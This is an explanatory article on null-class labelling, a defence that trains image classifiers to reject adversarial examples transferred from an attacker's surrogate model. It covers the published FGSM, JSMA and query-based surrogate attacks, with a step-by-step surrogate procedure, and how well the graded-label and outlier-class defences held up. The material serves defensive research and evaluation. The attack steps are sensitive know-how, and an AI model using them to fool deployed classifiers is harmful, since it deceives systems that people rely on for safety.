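# Null-class labelling: training a classifier to reject transferred adversarial examples

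## Adversarial examples, transfer between models, and the option to reject

Null-class labelling is a defence against inputs altered to mislead a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. The defender adds an extra output, the null class, which means "reject this input", and trains the classifier to assign altered inputs to it. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, aimed the method at attacks in which the attacker prepares a misleading input on their own model, then submits it to a target whose internals they cannot see. The protection depends on what the attacker knows about the null class and on how many ordinary inputs the classifier also rejects.

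### What a classifier outputs, and how to mislead it

A classifier with K labels produces K raw scores for each input, z₁ to z_K. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities a classifier assigns to the labels are all positive and add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence. A digit classifier has ten outputs, or eleven with a null class. Without a null class, the probabilities of the ten digits must add up to 1 even if the input is a photograph of a cat.

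An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. A clean input is one without such an alteration. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples for every deep network they studied by searching for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. Some of their tests used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise some sixteen times larger left the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them still got the right label, so the harm depends much more on which change is made than on how large it is.

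Researchers measure that size in three ways. L0 counts the features changed, which for an image usually means pixels, so a limit on L0 lets an attacker change a few pixels as much as they like. L2 is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. L-infinity is the largest single change, so a limit on it lets the attacker change every pixel a little. If an attacker shifts two pixels by 0.1 each, L0 is 2, L2 is about 0.14 and L-infinity is 0.1.

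The best-known quick attack works within an L-infinity limit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its true label and θ the model's parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the true label falls. Training changes θ to reduce the loss, whereas FGSM keeps θ fixed and changes x to increase it. For each pixel, the sign of the gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the loss. FGSM ignores the gradient's size and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

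Suppose a classifier for two-pixel images gives label A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 4x₁ − 4x₂, and gives label B the rest. The image (0.55, 0.45) truly belongs to A. Its score s is 0.4, so the classifier correctly chooses A with probability 0.60. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is about (−1.6, +1.6), with signs (−1, +1). Moving each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign changes the image to (0.45, 0.55). The score drops to −0.4 and A's probability to 0.40, so the classifier now chooses B.

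Each pixel contributed 0.4 to that drop of 0.8. In a linear model, the total drop is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels, so with 784 pixels and weights of the same size, a change of about 0.0003 per pixel would cause the same drop. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes add up in this way in deep networks too, and that this explains their adversarial examples, because they behave more linearly than people had assumed. At ε = 0.25, FGSM made one of their MNIST networks mislabel 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

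The saliency-map attack (JSMA) instead tries to keep the L0 distance small, meaning the number of features changed. It alters a few features at a time, picking those that most help to produce a chosen wrong label. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) succeeded with it in 97% of attempts against a digit classifier, changing 4.02% of the features on average, or about 32 of the 784 pixels.

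### Transfer and the surrogate attack

Both attacks need the model's gradients, and so its parameters. An attacker who lacks them can build adversarial examples on another model trained for the same task, because such examples often transfer, meaning that they mislead the target model too. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that examples built on a network with two layers of 200 units caused a network with two layers of 100 units to err 20.3% of the time, while examples built on the smaller network caused the larger one to err 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

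Those were the smallest changes that worked on the first model, and larger changes transfer better. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained several models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits and attacked the networks with FGSM at ε = 0.3. At least 49% of the examples transferred between deep networks, and more than 94% between logistic regressions, which are simple linear models. Even a decision tree, which classifies by a chain of yes-or-no tests and has no gradient, mislabelled 87.42% of the examples built on a logistic regression.

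Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the same linearity. The effect of a change depends on its direction rather than the exact point where the input ends up. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the others. In their experiments, when a deep network and a simple softmax classifier both mislabelled an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers thought linearity explained a good share of the transferred errors, but not all of them.

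The attacker's own model is the surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build one for a target that returns nothing but labels:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a network design suited to the task. Its exact layers turn out to matter little.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record the labels that come back.
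4. Train the surrogate on those inputs and labels.
5. Make new inputs by moving each old one a small step along the signs of the gradient of the surrogate's output for its label. Add them to the set and go back to step 3, for a few rounds.
6. Build adversarial examples on the finished surrogate, with FGSM for instance, and send them to the target.

The fifth step reduces the number of queries by concentrating them where the surrogate's output is changing and where it is most useful to know the target's boundaries between labels. When the team queried with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. A network hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples produced by the method. The rates were higher for models hosted by Amazon (96.19%) and Google (88.94%), using simpler surrogates trained with 800 queries each.

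Attackers differ in their access to the target. A white-box attacker knows its parameters and can run FGSM on it directly. A black-box attacker can only query it, as in the steps above. Hosseini and colleagues added the blind attacker, who cannot query the target and trains a surrogate on a small labelled set of their own. Many authors call both of these last two attackers "black-box". According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, an attacker who trains on their own data relies partly on luck, whereas one who copies the target through queries can raise their success rate with more effort. With only 100 labelled digits for training and 50 more for checking, the blind attacker of Hosseini and colleagues still made an undefended digit classifier give a chosen wrong label for 66% of examples at a perturbation of 10% of the maximum, and for 78% at 20%. These percentages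 cover only examples that had already worked on the surrogate.

A blind attacker has no access to the target's parameters but may still know, or guess, that the target has a null class. The attacker can then train a defended surrogate, which is a surrogate with the same kind of defence. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Evaluating a defence only against attackers who don't know about it is not a hard test.

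Transfer has become much stronger since these early experiments. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them on the same 1,000 photographs, with no pixel changed by more than 16/255. Most of the attacks used a single surrogate, a standard image network called ResNet-50. They measured how often thirteen models, five of them defended, gave wrong labels. FGSM averaged 30.3%. MEF, a 2020s descendant of FGSM that looks for regions where the loss stays high all around the adversarial example, averaged 77.5%, and the strongest attack in the comparison, OPS, reached 91.2%. These averages somewhat overstate how well the attacks transfer, because the surrogate is one of the thirteen models.

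Vision transformers, a newer design quite unlike the surrogate, resist most of the attacks better than older networks do. On one of them, FGSM succeeded 11.9% of the time and MEF 68.4%. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, are far weaker, with a best average success rate of 56.6% and almost no success against most of the defended models. The untargeted figures matter more for a null class, since any wrong label will usually serve the attacker.

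How well adversarial examples transfer depends on the surrogate model as well as the attack. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, expect examples to transfer better from surrogates that resemble the target. They argue that nobody can feasibly test a model against every surrogate an attacker might build, and recommend testing with some surrogates close to the target and some far from it. A low transfer rate from one surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the rate from another will be low.

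### Giving the true label or giving none

The oldest of the standard defences is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples that keep their true labels. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a mixture of two losses:

α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the loss on the clean input and the second is the loss on its FGSM version, both with the same label y. Training used α = 0.5 and fresh adversarial examples as the model changed. On MNIST, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on clean digits also fell slightly. Examples transferred from the original, undefended model still caused a 19.6% error rate. The attacker with less knowledge did slightly better, which is odd and suggests that one step of FGSM was no longer the strongest attack on the trained model. When the trained model made an error,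 its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Adversarial training still offers some protection. In the 2026 comparison, the adversarially trained model mislabelled 60.9% of the OPS examples, while every undefended model mislabelled more than 90%. Even weak attacks have a success rate of about 40% against the adversarially trained model, but Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, so many of those are probably images that the model would mislabel without an attack.

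The aim there is to recover the true label, which is difficult because the classifier has to identify the input correctly despite the alteration. To reject an input, it only has to detect that something is wrong. Hosseini and colleagues argue that rejection is often safer, because a rejected medical sample may require one more test and a rejected road sign may mean returning control to the driver, while a confident wrong answer can do real harm.

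A classifier can reject inputs without a new output by refusing any input on which its confidence falls below a threshold, as many systems that pass hard cases to a human do. This works poorly against FGSM examples, on which average confidence is 97.6%. A threshold catches inputs near the boundary between two labels, but a strong adversarial example lies well past it. Because the probabilities add up to 1, any probability the true label loses under attack goes to the other labels, and in a nearly linear model the scores grow more extreme the further the input moves. A threshold high enough to stop such examples would also refuse every clean input on which the classifier was slightly less confident.

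Confidence thresholds fail on the usual networks but can work on other kinds. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a shallow radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to patterns it has stored. It misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits, so a threshold would have worked well. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions built to resist attack proved hard to train.

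Training classifiers to reject some inputs predates research on adversarial examples. Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, trained digit readers on images that were not digits. Some systems had an extra output for the "rubbish class"; others learned to spread their probability evenly over the digits when shown rubbish, so that a threshold could catch it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary MNIST network gave some digit a probability above one half on 98.35% of images of pure random noise. Training removed all these errors without reducing accuracy on clean digits, but one FGSM step applied to the noise still produced images that fooled the trained network. Learning to reject rubbish is evidently much easier when it has not been optimised to fool the classifier.

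### Scoring a classifier that can refuse

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the output differs from the true label. Under that definition, every rejection by a classifier with a null class would count as a success for the attacker. Hosseini and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the output is neither the true label nor null. They reason that an attacker normally wants to pass unnoticed, and a null output signals that something is suspicious.

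| Output | On an adversarial example | On a clean input |
|---|---|---|
| True label | Recovered | Correct |
| Null | Detected | False rejection |
| Any other label | Error: the attack succeeds | Error |

The recovered, detected and error rates are shares of the adversarial examples and add up to 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so rejecting a clean input lowers it.

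A classifier that answers null to every input has an error rate of zero under this rule against any attacker, including a white-box one, but it also has a clean accuracy of zero and a false rejection rate of 100%. An error rate for a null-class defence therefore means little without the results on clean inputs. Clean accuracy alone is not enough, because at 97% accuracy the other 3% of inputs may have been given wrong labels or rejected, and these have different consequences.

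Even a small false rejection rate can matter a good deal when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial and the classifier rejects 2% of clean inputs, then out of every thousand inputs it rejects about twenty clean ones and at most one adversarial one. Whoever inspects the rejected inputs may soon stop looking closely.

The rule also favours the defender by counting every rejection of an adversarial example as a failed attack. A null may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a car from recognising a stop sign.

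## The original method: graded NULL labels, 2017

Hosseini and colleagues started from an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer. Two classifiers trained on the same kind of data draw the boundaries between labels in roughly the same places. An adversarial example built on the surrogate is therefore close to one the attacker could have built on the target, and the difference between them is a kind of noise. Ordinary classifiers usually give a noisy input the same label as the original, because their outputs change smoothly as the input changes. This helps with badly scanned digits, but it also means that they usually misclassify a noisy version of an adversarial example too.

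A month later, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close the boundaries are. They moved MNIST digits in the direction of an adversarial example until a network changed its answer, which took an average L2 distance of 1.64. Along the same line, a second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from the first. Their attacks moved each digit by 5, far enough to cross both.

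The same experiments lend some support to the claim about noise, since they show that an attacker does not need one exact perturbation to mislead the target. For an average digit, Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 mutually perpendicular directions that misled one simple network, and about 25 of them also misled another. Random mixtures of these directions misled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With convolutional networks, the image-recognition design that Hosseini and colleagues used, the rates were 80% and 63%.

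Adversarial training only increased the average gap between the boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, still much too small to stop an attack of size 5. Null labelling tries to make the classifier output NULL on the far side of the boundary, so it doesn't need to move the boundary out of the attacker's reach. There was some reason to think this could work. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, so transfer is not inevitable, even between models that are easy to attack directly.

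### Training in three steps

The method aims to train a classifier that shifts more probability from the true label to the null class, rather than to a wrong label, the more an input is altered.

**Initial training.** The defender first trains the classifier on clean inputs only, because adversarial examples built on a network with random parameters would not resemble those that threaten the trained one. Hosseini and colleagues did this for one epoch (one pass through the training data).

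**Estimating the null probability.** The defender next works out how much null probability a change of a given size deserves. This uses validation inputs, which are labelled inputs kept out of training. A greedy attack alters each of them one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel that the gradient shows will raise the loss most, and stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. The number of altered pixels shows how fragile the classifier is at that input. A function f collects the results:

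f(ε) = the share of these adversarial examples with less than a fraction ε of their features altered

Suppose the attack is run on 1,000 digits and 600 get a wrong label before it has altered 16 of the 784 pixels, or about 2%. Then f(0.02) is 0.6, and a training digit with 2% of its pixels altered gets a null probability of 0.6. The function rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at N_max, the number of altered pixels that is enough to change the label of every validation digit.

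Hosseini and colleagues calculated f once, after the first epoch, and kept it for the 200 epochs that followed. The grading therefore reflects how fragile the classifier was very early in training. They don't report how much f would have changed by the end of training.

**Adversarial training.** In each epoch, the classifier trains on either the clean version of each input, with probability β, or an adversarial version. (The paper uses the letter α both for this probability and for the values of f.) Training alternates between two problems:

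δ* = argmin over δ of J(θ, x + δ, Z_T), with n features altered and n drawn at random from 1 to N_max

θ* = argmin over θ of β · J(θ, x, Z) + (1 − β) · J(θ, x + δ*, Z_A)

"Argmin" means the value that makes the expression smallest. The loss J now compares the classifier's output with a whole vector of target probabilities and shrinks as the two get closer. To find δ*, training holds the classifier fixed and searches for a change to the input that moves the output towards Z_T, the attacker's target. To find θ*, it holds that change fixed and adjusts the classifier so that its output approaches Z on the clean input and Z_A on the altered one. Training rebuilds the adversarial examples as the classifier changes, so it can correct new weaknesses as they appear.

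The attacker's target Z_T is zero for the null class and 1/K for each of the K ordinary labels, which is 0.1 for each digit. Hosseini and colleagues call this a soft target because it raises all the wrong labels together instead of picking one. The zero matters because an attack that only moved an example away from its true label could succeed by landing in the null class, and the classifier would learn little from an example it already rejects. Hosseini's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describes this problem in a later version of the method.

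Each adversarial example takes one gradient calculation. The sign of the gradient shows whether a pixel should become 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the gradient times the distance the pixel would move estimates the effect on the loss. For example, turning a pixel white from 0.2 moves it by 0.8, so with a gradient of −3 this should lower the loss by about 2.4. A pixel at 0.95 has a steeper gradient of −5 but only 0.05 left to move, so turning it white would lower the loss by 0.25. The attack ranks all pixels by this estimate and alters the top n at once.

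This means training takes little computation, but the attack is crude because it relies on a single gradient even when it alters a hundred pixels together. Every example it produces has a few pixels altered a lot, so training never includes FGSM examples, which have every pixel altered a little.

### The target vector for ten digits

The target for a clean input, Z, uses label smoothing, an existing technique that discourages overconfidence and tends to improve accuracy on new data. The true label gets a probability q slightly below 1, the other ordinary labels share the rest equally, and the null class gets zero.

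For an adversarial example, the defender takes the null probability p from f and shrinks everything else by the factor 1 − p:

- true label: q(1 − p)
- each other ordinary label: (1 − q)(1 − p) / (K − 1)
- null class: p

With ten digits, q = 0.9 and p = 0.6, the true label gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Each of the nine wrong digits gets 0.1 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.0044, and the null class gets 0.6. The eleven numbers add up to 1. The same formula gives these targets for other null probabilities:

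| Null probability p | True label | Each wrong digit | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.0111 | True label |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.0078 | True label |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.0044 | Null |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Null |

The null class overtakes the true label when p > q(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + q) > q, so the switch happens at

p = q / (1 + q)

For q = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.47. Without label smoothing, q would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.5, so smoothing makes the classifier reject a little sooner. Since p comes from f, the rule for digits is to reject an input once it has been altered by an amount that fooled the early classifier on about 47% of validation images.

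In these targets, the true label is 81 times as probable as any wrong digit for every p below 1. But a trained network only approximates its targets, and an attacker looks for the inputs where the approximation is worst.

### Why the labels are graded

Hosseini and colleagues rejected the simpler option of labelling every adversarial example null, however small the change, because new clean inputs also differ slightly from the training data. A classifier that learned to reject every deviation would reject many clean inputs too.

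Under a hard rule, the classifier would have to label an image of a 7 as a 7 but label a copy with one altered pixel as null. A network with smooth outputs can't do both well. It might split the probability between the two labels, or draw a very tight boundary around each training digit. A tight boundary could reject another person's 7, which will differ from every training digit by far more than one pixel. With graded labels, the copy's target is almost the same as the original's, and the null probability rises gradually as the alteration grows.

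*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) later used the same idea without an extra output. As the change to an adversarial example grows, its training target shifts from the true label towards equal probability for every label, which it reaches at the largest change used in training. The system then rejects any input it classifies with low confidence. The main difference from Hosseini and colleagues' design is that the probability taken from the true label is spread across the other ordinary labels instead of going to a NULL label.

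Graded targets do not guarantee graded behaviour, though. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested the confidence-calibrated method on MNIST with L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. It did well on the usual measures, rejecting only 1.82% of clean digits. But for 99.30% of the test digits, they found a change no larger than 0.02 that made the classifier reject. It could reasonably have been expected to classify digits correctly despite changes that small.

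Chen and colleagues argue that an evaluation should penalize rejections of slightly altered inputs. One of their proposals sets the penalty for rejecting an input altered by r at (1 − r/ε)^t, where ε is the largest change allowed and t controls how fast the penalty falls as r grows. With t = 1 and ε = 0.4, the penalty for rejecting an input altered by 0.02 is 0.95, nearly the same as for a wrong label, while the penalty for rejecting one altered by 0.38 is 0.05. This applies the reasoning behind the 2017 training labels to evaluation as well. Hosseini and colleagues observed that their classifier usually gave slightly altered inputs their original label, but they did not search for the smallest change that would trigger a rejection. The 2023 result suggests that such a search could have found many slightly altered inputs that the classifier rejected.

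### Results on digits and traffic signs

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of about 52,000 colour photographs of 43 kinds of sign. They converted the photographs to greyscale and shrank them to 28 by 28 pixels, the same size as the MNIST digits. The networks were small even for 2017, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones.

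They set β to 0.5, so that half the training was on clean inputs. They chose q by accuracy on the validation data, which gave q = 0.9 for digits and q = 0.6 for signs, and kept the version of the network with the highest validation accuracy. They did not tune q or the choice of network to the attacks used in the test, which makes the results somewhat more credible.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, digits | Clean accuracy, signs |
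|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.35% | 97.77% |
| Null labelling | 99.46% | 97.37% |
| Adversarial training, L0 | 98.81% | 97.05% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 99.39% | 96.80% |

Null labelling barely changed accuracy on clean inputs. It classified 11 more of the 10,000 test digits correctly than the undefended network did, and about 50 fewer of the 12,630 test signs. Differences this small could come from random initialization. Hosseini and colleagues report no results for label smoothing without a null class, so the gain on digits could also come from smoothing alone. In the table, null labelling was at least as accurate on clean inputs as adversarial training.

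The attacks altered inputs by 2.5% to 20% of the maximum. An L0 attack turned about 20 to 157 of the 784 pixels black or white, which is easy to see at the upper end. FGSM shifted every pixel by 0.025 to 0.2. The attacker had the same 150 labelled digits as in the attack on the undefended network, or 250 labelled signs.

On digits, no adversarial example transferred to the defended network, whichever attack the attacker used and whether or not they could query it. Against the undefended network, an attacker who couldn't make queries had succeeded with 78% of targeted examples. An earlier attack had succeeded with 55.53%, even though it used queries and larger changes (about 29%).

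How much a success rate of zero shows depends on how many examples were tried. The attacker built them from the "available data". If that means the attacker's own 150 digits, a true success rate of about 2% could still have produced no successes. Tampering is also unusually easy to spot in MNIST, because most of each image is plain black. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, warn against evaluating a defence on MNIST alone.

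On the signs, L0 attacks transferred at a rate close to zero, and L-infinity attacks at less than 10%. The classifier usually gave slightly altered signs their true label and rejected heavily altered ones. Most of its mistakes were on moderately altered signs.

The target vectors suggest why. For signs, q is 0.6, so the null class overtakes the true label at p = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The target probability of each is then 0.375, the lowest value for the top class, compared with 0.6 for a clean sign and 1 for a heavily altered one. A wrong label therefore needs the least probability to become the top class when a sign is moderately altered. For digits, the lowest value is 0.47, so a wrong label needs slightly more.

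The gap between the two kinds of attack probably comes from training, which used only L0 examples. The function f measures a change by the number of features altered. FGSM alters nearly all of them, so it would count as a very large change even if each pixel shifted by 0.025. It's encouraging that the classifier still rejected or correctly labelled more than 90% of the FGSM examples. But an attacker can choose FGSM, which worked better than the L0 changes the classifier was trained on.

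### A surrogate with its own null output

The black-box attacker in these tests could send inputs to the target and see when it returned null. The attacker trained a model on their own clean data for 50 epochs, then for another 100 epochs alternated between clean inputs and new adversarial examples, which they labelled by querying the target.

The attacker can discard the examples that come back null, or add a null output to the surrogate and train it to reject them as well. Hosseini and colleagues tried both and reported results for the version with the null output because it worked slightly better. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) described a similar attack on defences with a null class, but discarded the null-labelled inputs to keep the attack simple. The 2017 finding suggests that this makes the attack slightly weaker.

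Even the better version gained little from its queries because the target labelled most of them null, which reveals that an input is suspicious but not which ordinary label it is close to. Queries are much more useful against an undefended target. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 digits and, after nine rounds of queries, had a surrogate that agreed with an undefended network on 89.28% of labels.

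This test was weaker than it may seem, because the surrogate had a null output but the attacker had not trained it with the three steps above. The surrogate learned what to reject from the target's answers to queries built on one or two hundred inputs. An attacker who had read the paper could have run the whole method on the public MNIST training set and attacked the resulting model. If most queries came back null, the attacker could also have made smaller changes to the inputs to find where the target stopped giving ordinary labels, which on signs is also where it made most of its mistakes.

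### Sending rejected inputs to a person

Hosseini and colleagues intended the null class to work alongside human review. In systems that already pass low-confidence inputs to a person, a null output would also prompt a review, and the reviewer could inspect the input or take a new measurement.

This depends on rejections doing little harm, which is more plausible for a medical sample than for a moving car. Chen and colleagues give the example of a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. If the classifier rejects it, the car may have no suitable response, and a person has to step in and adjust the speed. They count the lost service and the demand on human attention as drawbacks. An attacker who can't make the car misread the sign may still be able to force a person to step in repeatedly.

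Hosseini and colleagues give no separate false rejection rate, so it is unclear how much work the reviewers would have on an ordinary day. Their clean accuracy shows only that at most 0.54% of clean digits and 2.63% of clean signs were rejected. They nonetheless conclude that the method works "without wrongly flagging the clean test data", and criticise another detector from the same year for not reporting its false alarm rate.

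Hosseini and colleagues also hoped that the null class would catch more than adversarial examples. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, but an ordinary classifier must label every input. A null class could in principle cover the rest of the space. However, the training examples all lie fairly close to real digits or signs, and the researchers report no tests on unrelated images or random noise. They also tried training a classifier to give invalid inputs equal probability for every label, as in earlier work on "rubbish" inputs. They report that this gave a worse balance between clean accuracy and detection, but give no figures.

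### Attacks missing from the 2017 tests

Hosseini and colleagues did not test a white-box attacker, which was outside their stated aim of defending systems that hide their parameters. Their results therefore don't show how much of the protection would remain if the parameters leaked. This also matters for transfer attacks, because a surrogate that copies the target closely enough gives the attacker much of what a leak would.

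The attacks they did run were fairly weak. FGSM and its L0 version use a single gradient, and the targeted attack picks one pixel at a time and never revises earlier choices. Attacks that adjust the whole image over many steps already existed, and the paper cites some of them. Carlini and Wagner used one later that year to defeat ten detectors. Null labelling was not among the ten, but the single outlier class of Grosse and colleagues was, and they defeated it using a surrogate trained on half the MNIST training set.

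Hosseini and colleagues also limited the attacker to 250 labelled samples, though they note that more samples make the attacker more successful. Even an attacker with little data can do better than theirs did. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) describes how to train a surrogate on a small set of images, without querying the target, so that its adversarial examples transfer well. Against an adversarially trained network, these examples cut accuracy to 39.24%, compared with 54.12% for a simpler baseline. In some cases the attack did as well as attacks that could query the target.

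The experiments also used only one image size, 784 grey pixels. An ordinary photograph has hundreds of thousands of coloured pixels, which gives an attacker far more small changes to combine.

The method was still well received. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) called it "the most effective defense against the adversarial attacks to date". The survey restates the three steps but adds no new test, so its verdict rests on the original experiments.

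### Hosseini's 2019 redesign

Hosseini's dissertation filled some of these gaps with a new version of the method, in which the extra output is called the outlier class. This version keeps the graded labels but drops the function f. Adversarial examples with small L-infinity changes keep their true label. For larger changes, the target depends on the probability the classifier currently gives the true label. If that probability is 0.3, the target is 0.3 for the true label and 0.7 for the outlier class. The targets therefore change as the classifier learns, instead of being fixed after one epoch.

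The training attack is also stronger. It maximises the product of two losses:

J(θ, x + δ, true label) · J(θ, x + δ, outlier class)

If the classifier is certain of either answer, the loss for that answer is zero, which makes the product zero. The attack can only make the product large by making both answers unlikely, which means producing a wrong label. It searches with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM-like steps and keeps the total change within a limit.

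Hosseini tested the trained classifier on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The figures for adversarial examples are the shares that the classifier either labelled correctly or rejected.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, undefended | 99.4% | 92.5% |
| Clean accuracy, with outlier class | 99.3% | 81.0% |
| White-box attack | 99.2% | 52.4% |
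| Transfer from a defended surrogate | 99.6% | 94.7% |

The digits again look almost perfectly safe. On photographs, the classifier lost 11.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, and the best white-box attack still got a wrong label for nearly half the inputs. Even that result may overstate the defence's robustness. The white-box attack failed on 85.9% of inputs with 100 steps of 1/255, on 58.5% with 1,000 steps a tenth of that size, and on 52.4% with 10,000 steps a hundredth of that size, with no sign that the failure rate had stopped falling.

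The method still worked best against transferred examples. Here the attacker's surrogate had the same training data, network design and training method as the defender's classifier, and differed only in its random initialization. This attack was much stronger than one using a surrogate trained on 150 digits, but it produced wrong labels for only about 5% of the photographs. Hosseini attributes most of those to mistakes the classifier would have made on clean inputs anyway. Examples from an undefended surrogate never succeeded.

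Hosseini added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs and found that the classifier's confidence soon moved from the true label to the outlier class. If a transferred example is a noisy version of an adversarial example built on the target, a classifier that rejects noise should reject it too. On one photograph examined in detail, a step in the surrogate's adversarial direction lowered the target's confidence in the true label about as much as a step in a random direction.

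The same sensitivity could cause problems in ordinary use, since a cheap camera or bad light also adds noise. The dissertation does not report how many of the clean photographs the classifier got wrong were rejected and how many were given a wrong label.

A simple model in the dissertation shows how much rejection can help. Each input has five measurements, centred on +0.5 for one label and −0.5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier adds them up and labels the input by the sign of the total. It is right on 86.8% of clean inputs, and on 71.2% if an attacker can shift every measurement by 0.25. All five measurements are equally fragile, so giving some of them more weight won't help. If the classifier instead rejects totals close to zero, using the best threshold for an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, it labels 79.9% of clean inputs correctly and avoids a wrong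 label on 79.9% of attacked ones. The average of the two rates rises only from 79.0% to 79.9%. Against an attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.49, it rises from 68.9% to 71.6%.

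## A single outlier class for all adversarial inputs, 2017

A month before the graded NULL labels appeared, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) described a simpler null class, which they called the outlier class, in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. Every adversarial example gets the same hard label, null, however many features the attack altered. They tested the idea on digits, malware and medical data. They also tested it against an attacker whose surrogate has the same defence, which Hosseini and colleagues did not do in their 2017 experiments.

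### The argument from distributions

For each label, Grosse and colleagues distinguish the real distribution of inputs from the learned one, which a classifier approximates from a limited training set. They argue that an altered 7 that people still read as a 7, but the classifier mislabels, belongs to the real distribution of 7s but not the learned one, because otherwise the classifier would have labelled it correctly. They conclude that adversarial examples must follow a distribution of their own, which a statistical test should detect given enough examples.

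This argument is not conclusive, because classifiers also mislabel a few ordinary test digits, and nobody concludes that those come from a different distribution. The argument also does not show that two different attacks depart from clean data in the same way. If they did, it would be much easier for one class to cover both.

To look for the difference, Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of inputs:

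MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are clean inputs, y and y′ are suspect ones, and k is a kernel, a function that gives a high value to a pair of similar inputs. If both sets come from the same distribution, inputs are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The researchers resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a value as large as the one they observed, and flagged the batch if this was less than 5% of the time.

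On MNIST, the test flagged batches of 50 FGSM examples in all 200 trials. It needed 100 examples to detect JSMA, and even with 500 it missed a decision-tree attack that alters about one pixel per digit. Mixing clean inputs into a batch made the adversarial ones harder to detect. The MMD also reacts to changes unrelated to an attack. Clean test digits scored 0.105 and weak FGSM examples (ε = 0.07) scored 0.281, but mirrored digits scored 0.306.

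Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with a stronger attack. The test failed to detect batches of 100 adversarial digits and, on CIFAR-10, a batch of 10,000 adversarial photographs. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to flaws in the test. Its kernel compared raw pixels and was not tuned to the task. The test also assumed that the inputs were independent, although an attacker may make several from one photograph. When Gao and colleagues corrected these flaws and compared features from a late layer of a trained network, the test detected the attacks. The distributions of adversarial and ordinary inputs therefore do differ, at least for the attacks they tried.

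Small batches remain a problem. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that a test of this improved kind flagged 91% of adversarial batches of 100 inputs but only 59% of batches of 20. Their own statistics, which compare how widely the features spread and how they respond to noise, flagged nearly all batches of 10 when no pixel changed by more than 4/255. But even a perfect batch test doesn't identify which inputs an attacker has altered, so Grosse and colleagues added the null class to do that.

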